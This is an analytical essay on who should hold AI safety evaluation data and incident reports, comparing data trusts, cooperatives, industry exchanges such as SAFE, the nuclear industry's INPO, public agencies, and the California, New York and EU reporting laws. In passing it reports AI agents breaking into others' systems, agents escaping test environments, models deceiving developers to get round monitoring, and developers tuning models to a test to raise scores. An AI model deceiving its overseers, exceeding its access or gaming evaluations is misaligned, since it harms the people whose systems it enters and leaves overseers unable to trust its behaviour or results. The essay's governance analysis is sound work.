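Suppose a trustee holds a secret test of 400 requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for attacking a power grid. A developer's new model answers 40 of them and refuses the rest. The developer asks to see the 40 so it can fix the model, and a regulator asks for all 400 to check the test. Publishing the failures would warn users, including companies that have built products on the model, but it would also show attackers which requests work.

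Whether a loyal trustee should grant the developer's request depends on whom the trustee serves. Refusing could leave a dangerous model in use for longer. But if the trustee agrees and the developer trains the next version to refuse those 40 test requests, the score could rise from 90% to 100% even though the model still answers similar ones. In the terms of Esposito and Zhang's formula, the trustee would have increased the exposure of the questions that could best show whether the next version was safer.

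| Beneficiary or purpose | The developer asks for the 40 failures | The regulator asks for all 400 requests | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | Yes, if it instructs the trustee to hand them over | Only if the developer agrees or the law requires it | Only if the developer agrees |
| All developers that pay for the test | Only if rivals get equal treatment | Only if it helps the group or the law requires it | Probably not |
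| The model's users | Yes for a real repair, no for a higher score alone | Probably, in confidence | A prompt warning, probably without the requests |
| Safety research, as a charity | A description of the failures, or requests due for retirement | Yes, in confidence, if it serves the research | Findings now, requests once retired |

In the simplest case, where the developer is the only beneficiary, the trustee is close to what lawyers call a nominee, who holds property for the beneficiary and has agreed to follow its instructions. Such a trustee could be perfectly loyal to the developer and still be useless as a neutral custodian.

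If several developers are beneficiaries, the arrangement resembles the joint-venture trust that Lau and colleagues describe. In their example, a phone company and a transport company give a trustee access to their data, and the owners choose the trustee's directors or instruct them through a committee. A duty of impartiality would prevent the trustee from giving one developer a private advantage. The trustee could still show every developer its own failures, which would be fair to all of them but could ruin the test. Under English law, adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to all the trust property can also usually agree to end the trust and take the property. The developers could then share out the test questions, and the public would have no standing to object.

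Users are harder to serve, even apart from the legal problem of so large a class, because their interests can conflict. Today's users would gain from an early warning, but giving one could spoil the test that next year's users need. A hospital that relies on the model may want full details of a failure, while people whom an attacker might target would prefer those details kept private. Choosing one group as the beneficiary therefore doesn't remove the conflict.

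Trustees already deal with a milder version of this conflict. A family trust might pay income to a widow for life and leave the capital to her children, so she would prefer high returns now and they would prefer growth. The trustee has to be even-handed, but both interests can be measured in money. An early warning to a hospital and the accuracy of next year's test have no similar common measure. Courts generally ask whether a trustee acted honestly, for a proper purpose and after considering what was relevant, and they leave a reasonable choice alone. A user group that disagreed with a trustee's decision on publication could therefore rarely overturn it in court.

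The settlor can narrow the trustee's discretion in the deed. The deed might require a warning within seven days of any severe failure, forbid the release of live questions to any developer, and let a regulator read them only on the trustee's premises. Rules like these make the trustee more predictable, and developers would probably insist on them. But the more the deed settles in advance, the fewer decisions the duty of loyalty governs, until the trust offers little more than a careful contract with an outside enforcer would.

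Delacroix and Lawrence largely avoid the problem by having many trusts, so that people with different views can join different ones. This is attractive for personal data, but with test sets it might push trustees to lower their standards, because developers would favour whichever trustee shared its questions most freely. A shared custodian has to settle disagreements internally. In *Designing decision making processes for data trusts*, Involve, a British charity that works on public participation, suggests that data trusts may be most valuable where many parties disagree about how data should be used, and that a trust's legitimacy then depends on how it decides. That seems right for AI safety, because a duty of loyalty gives the trustee's decisions legal force but doesn't settle whose interests come first.

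### From pilots to working institutions

The ODI ran three pilots from December 2018 to March 2019, with money from the British government. Each worked on a different problem:

- **Illegal wildlife trade.** With WILDLABS, a conservation technology network, the ODI examined how to share video and audio recorded in the wild. Academics had collected the material for research, while software developers wanted it to build tools against poaching.
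- **Food waste.** The ODI worked with WRAP, a non-profit organisation, on whether shared data could help to reduce waste.
- **City services in Greenwich, London.** This pilot looked at commercially sensitive data from charging-point suppliers, car clubs and parking sensors, along with energy data from a communal heating system in social housing.

The pilots were meant to produce designs and recommendations, and none had become an operating trust when the programme ended. The Open Data Institute reported "huge demand" for data trusts, but the wildlife partners still needed money to build theirs. Jeni Tennison, the ODI's chief executive, called for more funding and for research into how to monitor, audit and regulate data trusts.

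The wildlife pilot is the closest match for AI safety, because the people who collected the data and the people who wanted it had different aims. The ODI concluded that binding duties on trustees could help both sides accept the trustees' decisions. This hypothesis is sensible, but a four-month design project couldn't test it, because no trustee had to refuse a powerful applicant and nobody went to court over a breach.

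The Food Standards Agency's *Food Data Trust* (2021), a later British design, went into more legal detail. It covered the trust's independence, its contracts with data providers and users, and how to wind it up. An annex dealt with competition law, which developers that pool evaluation results would also need to consider. Because it was a plan for an institution, it again provides no evidence about how one performs.

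The Data Trusts Initiative, a research programme linked to the universities of Cambridge and Birmingham, promoted the bottom-up version. DTI (2021) described data trusts as a way for individuals to pool their data rights and have trustees decide how others may use the data. The initiative later supported three pilots, one in the Devon fishing town of Brixham, one in a Scottish study of mothers and children, and one among patients of family doctors. The last of these followed a public dispute over the British government's plan to collect the medical records of 55 million people. The government postponed the plan in 2021 after critics complained that patients had no real say.

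There is little public evidence that any of the three became a permanent trust. One likely reason is money, since a research grant can pay for consultation and legal advice but not for trustees who must serve indefinitely. Another is that the law doesn't let members transfer their data rights to a trustee, which limits what the trustee can do with them.

The wider record up to 2021 was similar. Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) surveyed 45 people who ran data trusts and similar projects or worked on related topics. It found that existing projects performed many of the functions of a data trust, but that meeting all the requirements, including having independent trustees with fiduciary duties, "remains a challenge". Its working examples were Driver's Seat, a drivers' cooperative, and Open Humans and MIDATA, two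 projects through which people share data about themselves. A survey of 45 enthusiasts is weak evidence about the whole field, but they were the people most likely to know if a full data trust had been running successfully.

### The civic data trust in Toronto

The most prominent attempt at a data trust came from Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, which in 2018 was planning a "smart city" district called Quayside on Toronto's waterfront. Sensors and cameras would have collected data in streets and other public places. Residents worried about surveillance and about a large technology company profiting from the city's data. People walking down a street also can't give meaningful consent to every sensor they pass.

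Sidewalk Labs responded by proposing a Civic Data Trust, which Lau and colleagues describe as an independent third party with power to approve and control the collection and use of data in the district. Companies would have assessed the risks of each proposed use under published guidelines. The trust was meant to benefit people, communities, government, industry and society, but the proposal did not explain whose interests would prevail if these groups disagreed, for example about a camera.

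Sidewalk Labs' proposed data trust for a Toronto district ran into trouble almost at once. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as an adviser to the company in October 2018, after learning that other companies in the district might be able to collect data that identified people. Sidewalk Labs could promise to remove identities from the data it collected, but it left the rule for other companies to a trust that did not yet exist. In 2019 it renamed the body the Urban Data Trust. That October it agreed with Waterfront Toronto, the public agency in charge of the site, to drop the idea and leave data governance to the agency. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty in the pandemic.

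The parties had given up the trust months before the pandemic, so the pandemic doesn't explain why it failed. A more likely cause is that Sidewalk Labs, the company with the most to gain from the data, had designed its own overseer. The trust might have been independent once it opened, but critics had to judge it by the company's own plan. Frontier developers that jointly proposed a trust for their own incident reports would face the same suspicion, even if their design was good.

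Consent is easier to obtain for AI safety evaluation data than for the data in Toronto's proposed Quayside trust. That trust would have dealt with data about passers-by who had never agreed to take part, whereas developers and benchmark makers can negotiate the terms before they deposit anything.

### A trust over AI training data

The nearest proposal in AI concerns training data rather than test data. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) suggest a national public trust that would control the data commercial developers need to train general-purpose models. It would gather internet material and the human feedback that developers use to refine their models. They argue that developers profit from work that millions of people put online, while those people have almost no influence over AI and suffer some of its harms. The trust could charge royalties and put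 them into a fund for the public.

The trust would first have to make developers use it. Developers can already collect most of the material online themselves, and Chan and colleagues accept that a complete ban on this is infeasible. They suggest that governments could require the trust's authorisation for commercial models trained on internet data. Alternatively, the trust could certify developers that use only its data, much as Fair Trade labels certify coffee. Certification would work only if customers noticed the label and enough of them cared to cover the developers' extra costs. Developers might also welcome carefully prepared data that saved them work and reduced their liability.

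A custodian of secret tests would have a stronger position than the training-data trust, because developers couldn't find the tests elsewhere and would have to accept its terms if they wanted a credible score. A custodian of near-miss reports would be worse off than the trust, which could at least gather its own material.

The proposal's plan for checking compliance is also relevant to test sets. The trust would verify that a developer had trained its model only on the trust's data, and that the model it released was the one the trust had checked. Chan and colleagues point to two kinds of technique, one that plants traces in the data that show up in a model's later behaviour and another that has the developer produce evidence of the training process. If such checks worked for the largest models, they would also show that a developer had not trained on a secret test, provided the trust had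 kept the test out of its own data. They would not detect a developer that had used the test only to choose between versions of a model.

The proposed trust could investigate developers that trained without authorisation and take them to court, and this enforcement role is a drawback in a neutral custodian. It may be acceptable for training data, which the trust would mostly gather without the developers' help, but not for near-miss reports. Chan and colleagues leave the legal framework for later work, so they don't specify whether the trustees would owe a fiduciary duty or who could sue them for breaching it.

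## Cooperatives and industry exchanges

The members of a cooperative own it and elect the people who run it, so they control decisions that a trustee would make on their behalf. Each member normally has one vote, however much money or data it has contributed. Directors owe their duties to the cooperative and, through it, to the members as a whole. Members also have duties, such as supplying data and keeping what they read confidential.

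A cooperative's neutrality depends largely on who its members are. If the leading developers formed one to hold their near-miss reports, equal votes would stop the largest developer from running it, so each could expect fair treatment from the others. But the cooperative would not be independent of developers as a group, because they would all have an interest in keeping embarrassing failures from the public, and nobody on the board would have to represent the public.

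Technology companies also pool information through bodies that look like cooperatives but distribute votes differently. A trade association promotes its industry's interests, often by lobbying, and tends to give the most say to the members that pay most. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, is legally a trade association, and the companies in its top tier of membership appoint most of its board. In a consortium, organisations work on a shared project and divide the votes by agreement. An information-sharing and analysis centre circulates warnings about attacks among the companies in one industry, and its founders may keep control. Eight American telecoms companies, including AT&T and Verizon, founded one whose board consists of their security chiefs, according to TeleInfoToday.

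### Five developers and a near miss

All of these bodies depend on members sharing information with one another that they would rather keep private. Suppose five developers each have one near miss to report. A developer that discloses loses 3 units of benefit through legal risk, staff time and embarrassment, while each of the other four gains 1 unit because it can avoid the same mistake. If all five disclose, each loses 3 units and gains 4, for a net gain of 1.

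Each developer would still do better by staying silent. If the other four disclose, a developer gets 4 by staying silent and 1 by disclosing. If none of the others disclose, it gets 0 by staying silent and −3 by disclosing. The difference is 3 whatever the others do, so developers that consider only their own interests will all stay silent and get nothing.

The result changes if only contributors may read the pool:

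| Other developers that disclose | Open pool: disclose | Open pool: stay silent | Contributors only: disclose | Contributors only: stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

If the other four developers have joined, disclosing is now better than silence, by 1 to 0. With only three others it breaks even, and with fewer it loses. The pool can therefore be stable with all five developers or with none. A developer that gives each of the others a probability $p$ of joining expects $4p - 3$ from joining itself, so joining is worthwhile only if it is more than 75% confident that each of the others will join.

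If confidentiality cuts each developer's loss from disclosing from 3 to 1, each gains a net 3 instead of 1 when all disclose. In an open pool, however, a developer that stays silent still avoids a loss of 1 whatever the others do, so it has a weaker reason to withhold data, but still has one. Combining confidentiality with a contributors-only rule works much better. A developer then gains if at least two others take part, and joining is worthwhile if it thinks each of the other four is just over 25% likely to do so.

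Publishing the lessons weakens the incentive to disclose, because outsiders and silent developers can read them without contributing. Let $s$ be the share of each report's value that reaches the public and $c$ what a developer loses by disclosing. When the other four disclose, a fifth developer gets $4 - c$ by joining them and $4s$ by staying silent, so it joins only if $s < 1 - c/4$. The custodian must therefore publish less than a quarter of the value if $c = 3$, and less than three quarters if $c = 1$. Strong confidentiality for individual reports lowers $c$, which lets the custodian publish more of the general lessons.

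These numbers are illustrative and leave out the benefit to the public, which may be the largest. They also cover only full disclosure or none, but a real developer could gain access to the pool by reporting a trivial near miss while withholding a serious one. Companies that deal with each other for years can sometimes sustain cooperation by punishing cheats, but they have to detect the cheating first, and a rival can't see an unreported near miss.

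A contributors-only rule already exists in a related field. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites in June, a confidential effort to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software, and invited organisations that contribute engineers or money. Organisations are probably more reluctant to share reports of their own failures than to contribute either of these.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

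The Open Secure AI Alliance has produced the most detailed plan for pooling AI incident reports. The chip maker NVIDIA launched the alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop open tools for securing AI. Its more than 35 founding partners included Microsoft, IBM and Cisco, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (StorageReview, *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*). Eight days after the launch, the alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) attributes the draft to contributors at Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members. Hugging Face had a particular reason to take part, since OpenAI's models had broken into its systems in July.

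SAFE would collect reports of incidents and near misses in confidence, warn the organisations affected, look for recurring failures and recommend controls based on them. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists three kinds of incident that members would have to report: an AI system getting into someone else's computers without permission, exposing confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects that it has no right to. Members would also have to report certain near misses. The duty to report would apply even if the system or its operator thought the target was a simulation.

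The draft sets a deadline for each step, as Axios and Channel Dive report:

- **As soon as possible:** tell the organisations affected.
- **Within 72 hours:** tell customers about a credible exposure of their data.
- **Within four business days:** send SAFE a first, confidential report.
- **Within 30 days:** publish a preliminary account, if security, the law and any investigation allow it.
- **Within 90 days:** report on repairs.

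Members would also preserve the evidence. *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) lists several kinds, including prompts, logs, the versions of the model and its safeguards, the credentials it used, and a full timeline. Reviewers would examine the surrounding software and staff as well as the model, and ask whether a supplier, such as a cloud company or an outside evaluator, had undermined a safeguard everyone relied on. If an agent had strayed into real systems, for example, SAFE might recommend blocking its outgoing connections by default and stopping it automatically whenever it was unclear what it was permitted to do.

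No single vendor or segment of the industry is supposed to control SAFE's findings. Membership would be open to developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, and government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". The Linux Foundation promises independent governance in its announcement but does not specify how members would divide seats and votes. The division matters because several of the companies behind the draft sell security products or the hardware that AI runs on. If SAFE recommended more monitoring of agents, some of them would probably sell more of it. They therefore have a stake in the findings, even though they are not the developers with the most to hide.

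NVIDIA's role was an obvious weakness, and on 2 September the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation. A single company no longer runs the project, but it still isn't independent of the industry, because companies provide the foundation's money and most of its directors. The move also didn't fill the gaps in the membership. The Stack reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had stayed out over concerns about people turning open-weight models into weapons, and had instead called for mandatory safety testing of all models. Wheatley reported that OpenAI published its own reporting framework two weeks after the move.

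In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. Since then, there has been no public sign of an adopted text, a pilot or a first report.

The sharing problem shows why the missing members matter. If three of the five developers in the example stayed out of a contributors-only pool, each of the two inside would give up 3 and receive 1. The comparison with SAFE is rough, because SAFE is still a draft with no members of its own, and many of the more than one hundred members of the alliance behind it would have other reasons to take part. But most of those members use AI or sell services around it, and they can't supply reports of near misses from inside the leading developers.

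Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, raises a different objection in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. SAFE's backers model it on the confidential reporting system for American aviation, which works partly because reports go to NASA, a public body with no commercial interest and no power to punish. SAFE has no equivalent, and Accascina found no international public institution in the draft. He fears a repeat of the internet's address system, where private coordination began in 1998 and took until 2016 to gain broad international legitimacy. He would keep SAFE led by industry but let bodies such as the OECD help define incidents and distribute the lessons. Under his proposal, reports would stay confidential and lessons would be public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that the company involved could not decide alone.

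Accascina's default is attractive, but it adds to the sharing problem, since developers that share nothing still benefit from every published lesson. It would work best alongside legal protection that makes reporting less risky, such as the limited immunity given to pilots who report promptly. Axios notes that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, a promise in law that a good-faith report won't be used against the person who made it. The alliance is relying instead on the security industry's habit of sharing warnings. An NVIDIA security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but this is weak evidence because the companies with the most to disclose had not joined.

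Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, doubted that legislators would ever grant AI companies such immunity after the summer's escapes. Flores added that air traffic controllers can see a plane go off course without a report from the pilot, whereas outsiders mostly learn about AI failures when a company chooses to tell them. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide "a common system of record, rather than no system at all".

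That answer is partly right. If members preserved the same kinds of evidence in the same format, investigators could compare failures that companies now describe in their own ways or not at all. Flores's objection is also weaker for intrusions than for other failures, because a developer gains less by staying silent when the victim may find out anyway. By his own account, Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion five days before OpenAI disclosed it. Most of SAFE's reportable incidents have a victim, but the objection holds for near misses that stay inside a developer's own systems. A common record could even make matters worse for a cautious company, because a plaintiff would ask a court for the same detailed evidence that SAFE asks the company to keep.

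The nearest public alternative in the United States is also unfinished. The government's AI Action Plan called for an information-sharing centre for AI security, which three federal bodies were to establish together, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported in February that officials and companies were still discussing the centre, with no known completion date.

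### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The best evidence that an industry can run a confidential safety exchange comes from American nuclear power, which created one after failing to share a near miss. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water, but realised their mistake in time. Operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania received no clear warning, and eighteen months later a similar fault and the same mistake led to a partial meltdown there. By the end of 1979 the industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

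Besides receiving reports, INPO sends teams to each plant every couple of years, including experienced staff from other companies' plants. The teams grade the plant, and INPO shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives, in front of whom a poor grade is embarrassing. It also circulates lessons from mishaps. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, an older document from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives INPO's membership as 27. It describes an unusual arrangement in which the companies oversee INPO but have also given it authority to press any one of them to change. INPO is not strictly a cooperative, but a cooperative of developers would need this kind of duty to fellow members.

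In 1980 a typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times, and by the early 2000s most went a year without an unexpected shutdown. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls the nuclear industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation. However, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The regulator tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and owners had strong financial reasons to keep their plants running. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no plants outside it to compare.

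Insurance gives the grades some force. INPO relied mostly on peer pressure at first, but its inspections now also affect the premiums charged by the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. In the sharing problem, a penalty of more than 3 for staying silent would make disclosure the better choice even if anyone could read the pool. The insurer can apply such a penalty only because inspectors visit the plants and look for problems themselves. If an insurer of AI developers had only the developers' own reports, it would risk charging honest developers more than those that hid problems.

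The threat of regulatory action matters too. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the two top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked once the company had lost permission to operate the plant. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats the power to revoke licences as an important last resort, and reports the argument that a standing threat of stricter regulation keeps industry self-regulation going.

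INPO's reviews can also miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up over years, and neither INPO's reviews nor the regulator's inspections had caught it.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission its reports on significant events on condition that they stayed private. A public-interest group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued to obtain them under freedom of information law. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold commercial information that a company had provided voluntarily and would not normally make public. The ruling protected candid reporting, but it also meant that people living near a plant could not read the reports.

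The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) have long worked closely together. In 1990 two members of Congress asked GAO, the government's auditor, to examine the relationship, which led to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). NRC and INPO also jointly prepared NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which reports on the country's nuclear safety under an international treaty. Such cooperation may spare both sides some duplicated work, but a similar arrangement for AI would be worrying if the public had no other source of information.

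Only part of this record applies to frontier AI. Nuclear operators in the 1980s were mostly local monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so they lost little by helping another plant. They also knew that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers compete directly, may gain business from a rival's scandal, and have no operating licence for a regulator to revoke. INPO is therefore good evidence for peer inspection backed by insurance and a strong regulator, but much weaker evidence for a voluntary exchange such as SAFE.

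### Patients as members

Health data cooperatives are closer to the textbook model, because their members are the people the data describe. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets people store copies of their health data in encrypted accounts and decide, study by study, which researchers may use them. Account holders can join the cooperative, and each member has one vote. MIDATA is a non-profit that puts any research revenue back into its work instead of paying people for data. Its projects include an app in which thousands of people with pollen allergies recorded their symptoms for researchers at Zurich's university hospital.

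Salus, a cooperative that citizens in Barcelona founded in 2017, set its terms of access in advance, so a member doesn't need to judge every request alone. Under its licence, the data can be used only for non-commercial health research, researchers must publish their results free of charge, identities are removed, and members can change their minds at any time.

These cooperatives show that members can keep control over access and that researchers will accept their terms. There is less evidence that they can grow large or support themselves financially. Most people who use them want to help with a study, and few want to attend budget meetings, so in practice a small group may make the decisions for everyone.

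For AI, the closest parallel would be a cooperative of users who donated their chatbot conversations, including the ones that went badly. Researchers could then study harms without waiting for developers to disclose them. The cooperative would have no access to near misses that happened inside AI developers. Once researchers had turned a conversation into a test question and run it on many models, it would also be harder to withdraw than data held by Salus.

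### The Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons

The leading developers have their own exchange, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models and ways to exploit them, about threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and about capabilities that could endanger the public, for instance by helping to make weapons.

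The Forum includes the developers that SAFE lacks, but its member companies fund and govern it, and outsiders can't read what they exchange. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many warnings members have sent, or whether a warning ever led another developer to fix something. Signing the agreement was progress because it gave rivals an agreed channel, but it is weak evidence that they disclose information that could hurt them.

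The exchange also does not pool evaluation results. In its report on outside assessments of models, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that its members want different things from assessors, that assessors design their studies differently, and that the lack of technical standards makes the results hard to compare. A custodian that collected all of these assessments might therefore still be unable to tell which model was safer.

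MLCommons, a consortium of companies, universities and non-profits, has done more to make results comparable. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers in twelve categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. Developers can practise on half of the benchmark's roughly 24,000 prompts, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for the official test. It grades each model on a five-point scale, mostly by comparing the model's rate of harmful answers with that of a set of reference models.

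Splitting the prompts this way also helps detect cheating, since a developer whose model does far better on the practice prompts than on the hidden ones has probably tuned it to the test. The consortium also avoids the main flaw in FrontierMath's original arrangement, because no single developer commissioned the questions or owns the answers. But MLCommons's members and funders include companies whose models it grades, and they could push for lenient categories or an easy passing grade without seeing the hidden prompts. Hiding the prompts protects the test from cheating by one developer, but the consortium also needs outside members and open methods to prevent a standard that suits all of them.

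### Competition law and the people left outside

Competition law can be an obstacle to these exchanges, and sometimes an excuse for not sharing. American and European law both forbid competitors to make agreements that restrict competition, and exchanging sensitive information can be evidence of such an agreement or an offence in itself. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which recommended that developers share incidents, warned that sharing strategic or research plans could raise antitrust concerns. An account of how an agent escaped from a test environment is much safer to share than the release date of the next model. Near-miss reports can contain both, so a custodian's staff should remove commercial details before any rival reads the reports.

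An agreement between competitors can break competition law even when it concerns safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over technical talks about cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies, along with Daimler, which escaped a fine by revealing the cartel, had told one another that they wouldn't clean emissions better than the law required, even though the technology allowed it. Developers in an exchange could end up colluding in a similar way if they went from comparing safeguards to agreeing how much safety was enough. A custodian can reduce this risk by letting each developer decide alone how to act on what it learns from the exchange.

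Legal protection for sharing is patchy. A 2015 American law exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats, but it may not cover the many AI near misses that don't involve an attack. Congress also let the law lapse in September 2025 before reviving it temporarily. According to CyberMaterial, Brian Harrell, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency, warned in 2026 that industry groups without federal oversight lack the antitrust immunity that used to support their work.

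Shutting rivals out can be illegal as well. The Associated Press, a cooperative through which American newspapers pool their news, once had rules that let members keep local competitors from joining. The Supreme Court struck these down in 1945. In 1985, in a case about a buying cooperative for stationery shops, the Court held that expelling a member is not automatically unlawful unless the cooperative has market power or controls something that rivals need in order to compete. A near-miss pool that included every leading developer might well fit that description.

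A contributors-only rule is easier to defend if anyone can meet it. An exchange that admits any developer willing to file reports on the same terms excludes only those who choose not to file. One that charges a high fee, or counts only contributions that a large company can make, would keep out small developers and universities, which may need the warnings most. Accascina has a similar worry about poorer countries. If only the founders take part in a pilot, they will have set the categories and gathered the evidence before anyone else joins.

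Independent researchers are the hardest group to include in an exchange, because they find flaws in other people's models and have no near misses of their own to trade. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, describe researchers who keep quiet about a flaw for fear of legal trouble, or report it to only one developer when it affects several. They propose a coordination centre that would take a standard report from anyone and pass it to every company affected. An industry exchange could do this for its members, but a researcher would have to trust it to warn companies outside the membership too, and to publish the flaw even if its members preferred not to.

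## Public agencies as custodians

A legislature can give a public agency the power to demand reports and to fine developers that withhold them. Trusts and cooperatives cannot do either, and an industry exchange gets only what its members choose to hand over. But the legislature can also rewrite the agency's duties or abolish it, so depositors have to consider how a later government might treat their data.

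An agency owes its duties to the public, while a trustee serves particular beneficiaries or a charitable purpose. The agency's duties come from statute, or sometimes from an executive order. Officials must stay within their legal powers, use them for the purpose the legislature intended and follow a fair procedure, but they don't owe any depositor undivided loyalty. If a statute lets an agency send a near-miss report to the health ministry, the developer that filed the report can't stop the transfer merely because it would harm the developer.

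Courts can block a disclosure that the statute doesn't allow, and occasionally they order an agency to act. They seldom help outsiders who only wish the agency had warned them, because claimants usually have to show that the agency's decision affected them in particular. Public auditors can act without waiting for a lawsuit, and legislators can question an agency's head in public or cut its budget. These checks work better against persistent neglect than against a single leak. Legislators can also put confidentiality at risk, because it is hard for an agency to refuse a committee that wants a developer's incident file for a hearing.

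### Powers and exposures

Governments have secure buildings, vetted staff and knowledge that private bodies can't lawfully hold. An evaluator can't judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons would work without knowing the right answer, which may be classified. This is one reason the US National Nuclear Security Administration has helped to assess Anthropic's models since 2024. Agencies also keep less dangerous secrets, such as the face images that NIST, the US standards institute, withholds from the companies whose recognition software it tests.

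Public agencies also face risks that private custodians don't. Anyone can request an agency's documents under public-records law, and an official's promise of confidentiality offers little protection unless an exemption applies. A change of government can also alter an agency's purpose. In 2025 the Trump administration reorganised the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The same year, British ministers renamed their AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and removed bias and free speech from its work. Both changes could be made without a vote because neither institute had its own statute.

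Pay is another weakness, though governments can fix it. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for AI models, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and to follow the hiring model of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has its own headhunters, pays technical staff far more than government usually does, and has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Recruiting from developers solves the shortage of expertise but brings in personal ties that can make a custodian less trusted.

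Public agencies have diplomatic interests that have little to do with AI safety. A British agency might hesitate to publish a damning result about an American model during trade talks, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the delay was diplomatic or technical.

### Who has to report what

California has had a reporting law since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its final text is in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Both laws cover developers of frontier models, meaning models that took more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train. They define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way, as any of the following:

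- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The laws define such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
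- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has come to harm, so near misses mostly fall outside both laws.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower computing threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, and it requires developers of such models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property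 or the environment. The Act requires only that reports come without undue delay. The code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply, adds deadlines.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer knows or reasonably believes that an incident has happened | Under the code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
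| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline in the code |
| Who else may see reports | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies, at the office's discretion | Foreign regulators, under confidentiality agreements |
| What the public gets | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | No incident summary under the code |
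| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of yearly sales |

Under the American laws, every frontier developer must report, but only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue face civil penalties for failing to. The state therefore can't use these fines to enforce the duty on a small company with a very capable model.

California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, which keeps the reports from journalists and rivals but not from enforcers. In California, the emergency office receives the reports, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. However, the office may pass reports to "appropriate state agencies", and nothing in SB 53 stops the Attorney General from using them against the developer. New York's office must consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General,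 and it can itself fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day. It also has more discretion over secrets, because California's officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before they pass a report on, while New York's are allowed to but don't have to.

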